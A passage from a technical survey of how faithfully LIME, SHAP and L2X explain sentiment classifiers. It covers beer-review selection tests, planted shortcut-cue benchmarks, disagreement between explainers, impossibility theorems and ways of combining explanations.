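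The 0.1 threshold widens this gap because the researchers remove the word only from the selection and run only the second half of the network. In the toy example, removing "very" from the selection leaves "good" and lowers the score by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. Masking "very" in the review lowers the score by only 0.2, because the network can select "nice" instead and return 0.7. With LIME and SHAP, the larger drop occurs only in copies where "nice" is masked too. In a real review with many other words of praise, masking a clearly relevant word might hardly change the rating.

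Camburu suggests checking for such spare words by running the network on the unselected words alone. If the rating differs from that of a blank text, at least one of these words would have mattered without the selected ones. The check can miss words that the network uses only alongside a selected word. In "The beer tastes nice, very good", for example, a network might use "nice" only when "tastes" is present, but "tastes" would be removed with the other selected words. Camburu left the check to future work, so nobody knows how many of the errors the test attributes to LIME and SHAP are genuine.

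SHAP's low error rates suggest that spare words did not distort the results much, at least for SHAP. Camburu suggests this may be because the reviews contain few spare words, or because the networks select most of them along with the necessary ones. In either case, the two kinds of explanation would usually favour the same words, and the test would be fair to all three explainers.

The filter has another weakness, which affects L2X as well. Removing all the unselected words together may leave the score unchanged even if some of them influenced it, because their effects can cancel. For example, Camburu and colleagues describe a beer model that adds up the scores for all aspects. Given the review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste," a network with the same rules could select just "amazing" and "appearance" and return the maximum score of 1. The filter would keep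 the review, since those two words also score 1 by themselves. But deleting "good" alone would lower the score to 0.4, because nothing would offset the complaint about the taste.

The proof in the 2019 paper overlooks this case because it assumes that if removing all the unselected words leaves the rating unchanged, none of them mattered. The thesis acknowledges the problem and proposes also removing the unselected words one at a time. That would catch "good" in this review, but it would miss some other cancellations. For example, if either "amazing" or "awesome" is enough to offset "horrible" and "awful", a review with all four words keeps its rating when any one of them is removed.

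The test can also penalize L2X when several selections are equally good. For "Tastes good, refreshing", a network might select "good" while L2X selects "refreshing". The test would count L2X's selection as a mistake, even though "refreshing" would have produced the same score.

These problems all make the explainers look worse than they are. The test can also be too lenient, because an irrelevant word that the network selected never counts against an explainer. Camburu therefore describes the test as a sanity check, not a complete evaluation. The results are stronger evidence against L2X, whose aim matches the test, than evidence that LIME and SHAP failed at what they are designed to do.

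### Planting a cue in the reviews

Another way to know the right answer in advance is to train a classifier on reviews with an artificial cue. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends this approach because, unlike words marked by human annotators, it shows what a model relies on. It also works on classifiers without the two-part design that the beer test requires.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME and several gradient-based methods in this way, but not SHAP or L2X. It begins with an SST-2 sentence containing the word "eastwood". For the same BERT prediction, one gradient method scored this word highest in the sentence and LIME scored it lowest. A developer could not tell from these results whether the classifier had learned to associate names with good or bad reviews.

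They then created cases with a known answer. They copied reviews from SST-2 and IMDb, inserted made-up tokens that appear nowhere else and set each label according to the tokens. Adding these copies made the training data 20% larger. There were three types of cue:

- **Single token:** one made-up token means "negative" and another means "positive".
- **Token in context:** those tokens determine the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
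- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two types, they also put single cue tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that a classifier had to learn the whole rule.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the cues. Classifiers trained on data with the cues correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing cues, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. Both groups of classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

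The table shows the proportion of cue tokens that LIME recovered, counting its top token for the single-token cue and its top two for the others. LIME used 3,000 masked copies and replaced hidden tokens with the unknown-word token. The recurrent network is an LSTM.

| Cue | Recurrent, SST-2 | Recurrent, IMDb | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
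| Token in context | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

LIME almost always found a cue that worked alone, but it did worse when two tokens had to act together, especially in long reviews. Even 0.66 is far above chance, since two random tokens from an IMDb review would almost never include a cue. But a user who saw only one token of a two-token cue would misunderstand the rule.

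The gradient method that scored "eastwood" highest found nearly all the cues in BERT, and its lowest result was 0.87. On the recurrent network, it recovered only about half the tokens in the two-token cues. LIME was more consistent across the two classifiers but was not the best choice for BERT.

LIME's settings had a large effect on its results. For the ordered pair on IMDb with BERT, LIME recovered 44% of the cue tokens with 100 copies and 70% with 1,000, but 3,000 copies added only one more percentage point. Deleting tokens, as LIME does by default, worked less well on average than replacing them. Replacing them with BERT's mask token worked less well than using the unknown-word token in almost every set-up. For the token in context on SST-2, the mask token scored 0.62 and the unknown-word token 0.88. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT does not encounter the mask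 token while it learns to classify. SHAP's partition explainer also uses the mask token by default, so it would be worth testing for the same problem.

The ordinary words in a review may support the same label as the cue, and an explainer could then reasonably select them. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

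The cues were unrealistically strong, however, because they completely determined the label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* used actors' names in short excerpts from IMDb reviews as weaker cues. It linked one name to positive reviews and another to negative ones in only 0.3% of the training data. This still misled a GPT-2 classifier, whose accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor's name to 54.3% with the name linked to negative reviews.

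Of the three explainers, this study covers only LIME. Each of 1,000 positive reviews appeared once with the planted name and once with a random name, and the study tested whether the planted names got larger weights. LIME separated the two groups better than Integrated Gradients and about as well as the study's own method, which is based on attention heads. The attention-head method left a wider gap between the groups, which would help a user who does not know how large a weight must be to be suspicious.

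Researchers have also varied the type of cue. *Data Staining* (Sippy, Bansal and Weld, 2020) trains a classifier to make a systematic error, without changing the texts, and an explainer should reveal that error. *XAI-Units* (2025) extends planted cues to chat models. It trains a model to give a fixed one-character answer whenever a prompt contains the rare word "Bumfuzzle", then measures how much of an explanation's positive weight falls on that word.

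### Adding and removing a sentiment word

The most recent of these tests, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), covers SHAP but not LIME or L2X. It makes small edits to SST-2 sentences and checks whether SHAP finds the effects of those edits inside GPT-2 Small. Here SHAP scores patterns of activity instead of words, and a second network extracts these patterns from one layer of GPT-2 Small.

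The study used 100 pairs of sentences for each type of edit. For insertions, it added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence that contained no words from a fixed list of sentiment words. For deletions, it removed the sentiment word from a sentence that contained exactly one word from the list. A good explanation should give higher scores to features whose activity changed in response to the edit than to randomly chosen features.

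The measure was the AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The deletions still affected the model's output. Its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions, compared with 70% of insertions. The study suggests that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect.

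Only the insertion result has a close parallel in token explanations, because LIME, SHAP and L2X can highlight an added "wonderful" but not a word deleted from the review. Two gradient-based methods did as well as SHAP on insertions and almost as badly on deletions, so the pattern is not specific to SHAP.

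## Whether agreement is evidence of correct attribution

Outside controlled tests, nobody knows which tokens a classifier ignored. A user can still run LIME, SHAP and L2X on the same review and trust the tokens that all three select. This works only if the explainers rarely make the same mistake.

### The case for trusting shared words

If two explainers work differently and their errors are independent, they will seldom both be wrong about a review, and even more seldom pick the same wrong word. In the aroma test by Camburu and colleagues, LIME ranked an irrelevant token first in 14.79% of reviews and L2X in 12.95%. With independent errors, both would do so in

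0.1479 × 0.1295 ≈ 1.9%

of reviews. Suppose that two wrong explainers always picked the same token, while two right ones did so only half the time. Even then, a shared first token would be one the network had selected in about 95% of cases.

How often LIME and L2X are both wrong on the same review is unknown, because Camburu and colleagues published only separate error rates for each explainer. Those rates are compatible with any joint error rate from 0% to 12.95%. At 12.95%, LIME would be wrong on every review where L2X was wrong, and its agreement might be no evidence that L2X chose correctly. Even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise the joint rate from 1.9% if they were independent to about 5.5%.

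The value of a second explainer can be written as a ratio. Once LIME has selected a word, L2X's selecting it too multiplies the odds that the word is relevant by

P(L2X selects it | relevant, LIME selects it) / P(L2X selects it | irrelevant, LIME selects it).

This ratio is large if L2X seldom repeats LIME's mistakes. If L2X repeats LIME's mistakes as often as LIME's correct choices, the ratio is 1 and L2X's agreement adds no evidence that LIME's choices are correct.

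### Errors that explainers share

LIME and SHAP are not independent. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in how they weight the masked copies of a review. If the two agree, the weighting probably matters little for that review, as it would if the effects of the words simply added up. Their agreement does not test the masking itself, because if the classifier reacts oddly to gaps in a text, both explainers fit their word weights to the same odd scores.

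Agreement tends to be highest between closely related methods. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP on images, where both masked the same regions. In Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT tests, the only pairs with even moderate correlations were a SHAP variant and the method it is built on. On IMDb, for example, Deep-SHAP had a tau of 0.48 with DeepLIFT and only 0.07 with LIME.

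Explainers can also share a tendency to select certain kinds of word. Kamp and colleagues found that the methods that agreed most on sentence pairs also had similar tendencies to select nouns, verbs and other word classes. Two such methods may overlap partly because of these tendencies, regardless of which words the classifier used.

All three explainers tend to select obvious sentiment words, but for different reasons. L2X may select "awful" because it usually occurs with a negative prediction, and LIME may select it because the classifier relies on it when other complaints are masked. Both can happen even if the classifier did not use "awful" in the full review. In the beer tests, all three explainers ranked "laces" highly in one review, and "mouthfeel" and "lacing" in another, although the networks had selected none of these words. Camburu and colleagues chose these reviews as illustrations,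 so they show that shared mistakes happen but not how often.

A shared set-up can also lead all three explainers to the same errors. They may use the same tokenizer and replace removed tokens with the same vector of zeros. If the classifier treats that vector as mildly negative, for example, all three may overrate the same words.

### Why L2X is the better second opinion

Agreement between LIME and L2X should be stronger evidence of correct attribution than agreement between LIME and SHAP. L2X, unlike the other two, never runs the classifier on masked reviews, so a strange response by the classifier to missing words can mislead LIME and SHAP without affecting L2X. For example, LIME could easily repeat SHAP's mistake about "Tastes" in the smell model for beer reviews, while L2X would have to make that mistake for a different reason.

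L2X's typical errors, such as encoding, or selecting words that fit the expected verdict, come from training a selector. LIME doesn't train one, so it is unlikely to repeat these errors for the same reason. But the language of the reviews can still mislead both methods, as "mouthfeel" and "lacing" show.

LIME and L2X also measure different things, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a fault than disagreement between LIME and SHAP. Even correct explanations may overlap only partly. For the toy review that scores 0.9, the correct two-word lists share only "good", which scores 0.6 by itself. Keeping only the shared words can therefore remove essential words as well as mistakes.

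### Agreement as a measure of quality

Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a way to evaluate explanations. The practice began with Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention weights must correlate with established explainers to count as faithful. Neely and colleagues argue that the established explainers barely correlate with one another on transformers, so none can serve as the standard. They also doubt that there is a single ideal ranking of the tokens. They conclude that without a known correct answer, a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

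This is a strong argument against penalizing an explainer for disagreeing with others, but a weaker one against taking some reassurance when dissimilar explainers agree. The existence of several good rankings also cannot explain all disagreement. *AttributionLab* (2023) found that methods disagreed even in synthetic settings with known relevant features, where at least some of the explanations must have been wrong.

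Kamp and colleagues cautiously accept agreement as a proxy for faithfulness. They appeal to reproducibility in science, where a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods confirm it. They consider the majority more likely to be faithful when one explainer disagrees with most of the others, though any of them could be wrong. They also warn that some methods correlate by design, which makes it hard to choose a representative set.

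Han and colleagues applied seven explainers to a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods gave similar explanations, while two gradient methods formed a separate group. On a linear model, those two recovered the coefficients, and the other five recovered each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Both results are legitimate, so the five-to-two majority reflects which methods the researchers included.

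Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, go further and train models so that explainers agree. Their training minimises

(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · (disagreement between two explainers),

where λ sets the importance of agreement. They measure agreement with a mixture of two correlations, one between the weights and one between the ranks. The two explainers in the formula are both gradient-based, because training requires explanations that change smoothly with the model.

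On housing data, with λ at 0.5, those two explainers ordered 96% of feature pairs the same way, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between explainers not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% for LIME and another gradient method. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data to check that the explanations had not become meaningless. On the electricity data, at least one random feature appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of predictions by ordinary models and 9.1% by models trained for agreement. Random rankings would have included at least one over 98% of the time. This rules out a complete breakdown of the explanations, but not subtler errors about the useful features.

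Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not by itself make a model more interpretable, though they think it may justify more trust in the explanations. Agreement is weaker evidence of correct attribution when a model has been trained to produce it. Training for agreement also creates a new model, so it cannot resolve a disagreement about a classifier already in use. They tested this method only on tables of numbers and did not include L2X.

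### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Most users have no reliable way to resolve a disagreement between explainers. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several explainers for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a model that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. In 68% of their answers, they judged the two explanations to mostly or completely disagree. When asked which one they would rely on, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies gradients by the input in 7.0%.

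People's reasons for preferring one explanation over another had little to do with the model. In 33% of cases they considered one method inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. In 32% one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they thought LIME or SHAP suited tabular data.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity to the model. The study was small and did not use text, but its results suggest a risk for sentiment analysis, where someone who trusts intuition would probably make the mistake of choosing "mouthfeel" over "gorgeous" for the palate model.

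Neely and colleagues recommend trying several explainers and having people check the results against their intuition, possibly alongside other tests. Checking against intuition has the same weakness, because it measures plausibility.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two explainers can disagree because they answer different questions, use different settings or have sampled too few masked copies. Only after ruling these out is it reasonable to suspect a fault. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a protocol with four steps:

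1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as whole words.
2. Compare how they represent missing features and which baseline they use.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no relevant difference.

LIME and SHAP often fail the first two steps, because their default masking differs and a user may have set SHAP to explain a logit instead of a probability. Once the settings match, running LIME ten times on the same review shows how much of the remaining difference is sampling noise.

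A disagreement that remains after all four steps may reflect the different weights that LIME and SHAP give to masked copies, rather than a fault. For L2X, the equivalent of a larger budget would be to train several selectors with the same k and check whether they keep choosing the disputed word.

Testing the classifier directly can resolve some disagreements between explainers. If two explainers disagree about five words, there are 32 ways to keep or mask those words while leaving the rest of the review intact. Scoring all 32 versions shows whether a word matters alone, only with another word, or not at all in that context. Ten disputed words produce 1,024 versions, still fewer than the 5,000 altered copies LIME scores by default. The result depends on what replaces the masked words, so repeating the test with a second kind of masking is worthwhile.

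A single faithfulness score is less informative because the result can depend on the measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when the test replaced features with zero, while two gradient methods were best when it added small amounts of noise.

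### What no list of weights can show

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any available simple model can achieve. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood of a review, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d.

For the toy review that scores 0.9, any additive model with a baseline and one weight each for "very", "good" and "nice" misses at least one of the eight masked scores by 0.225 or more. The Shapley values match the scores of the full and empty reviews exactly, but when only "very" and "good" remain, they predict 0.53 instead of the actual 0.9. LIME and SHAP still rank the three words identically, so even perfect agreement on order does not mean that the weights describe the model well.

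*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user wants to infer from a weight how the model responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether its output rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a given behaviour when it is present, and specificity the chance of not reporting it when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

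specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than random guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave in any chosen way near the input but differ further away, where the baseline lies. Changing the model's behaviour near the baseline can produce any desired weight without affecting the behaviour the user cares about. Every complete and linear method returns the same weight in this construction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients could therefore agree perfectly, given the same baseline, without providing any information about how the model responds near the input.

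The theorem applies only if the features vary continuously, the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the possible models include sufficiently flexible piecewise linear functions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or masked has only two, so the theorem does not directly cover LIME-style masking of reviews. It also does not cover LIME itself, which they treat as a local approximation, or L2X, which returns no additive weights.

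Readers can still make a similar false inference about words. A positive weight does not guarantee that removing the word would lower the score, as with "nice" in the toy review.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. They propose instead defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly. For one question about ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if the model's output changes gradually. Testing the effect of deleting one word from a review takes one extra query.

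*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations are uninformative when little or nothing is assumed about the model, but become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust enough. Agreement between LIME and SHAP is easier to interpret in that case, because the model can behave in fewer ways that both methods would miss.

Checking whether a ranking stays the same after the classifier is retrained does not easily show that it is correct either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rank such features differently. Words of praise often occur together in reviews, so a retrained classifier may rely on different ones. A ranking that stayed the same for both classifiers could misrepresent at least one of them.

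### Combining explanations

Averaging can make explanations less noisy, but it does not remove errors they share. If two weights have the same noise variance σ² and a noise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging LIME and SHAP attributions halves the variance if their noise is independent, but reduces it by only 10% if the noise has a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both explainers share. L2X does not fit naturally into such an average because its selections have no signs or additive weights, though its selections can be counted as votes.

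Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of combining the results of several explainers, including LIME and Shapley values. They trained five types of model on each of four artificial datasets and checked whether the top five features included all the relevant ones. In one dataset with 20 features, the label depended on whether F2 · F3 / F9 was less than F17, and the other 16 features were noise.

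The results depended heavily on how the explanations were combined. Averaging the ranks identified the relevant features in only 2 of 20 tests, and the harmonic mean always failed. The researchers' own method worked best. It rescales the weights and counts explanations more heavily when the model is accurate and confident.

However, the test compares explanations with the rule behind the data, which may not be the rule a model learned. On one table, a nearest-neighbour model had an AUROC of only 0.595, little better than chance. A faithful explanation of that model might well have included noise features, which would have counted as errors in the test. Giving accurate models more weight helps recover the rule behind the data but does not make an explanation of an inaccurate model more faithful.

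In their sentiment comparisons, Camburu, Liang, Vo and their colleagues did not report whether words selected by several of LIME, SHAP and L2X are more often correct than words selected by only one. They also did not test an average of the explanations against known answers.

The beer networks would allow a direct test. For each review, a researcher could count how many explainers place each token in their top five, then calculate how often tokens chosen by one, two or three explainers are ones the network did not select. The comparison should use lists of equal length, because a shorter list usually contains fewer mistakes regardless of agreement. If the explainers agree on two words, for example, those words should be compared with SHAP's top two.
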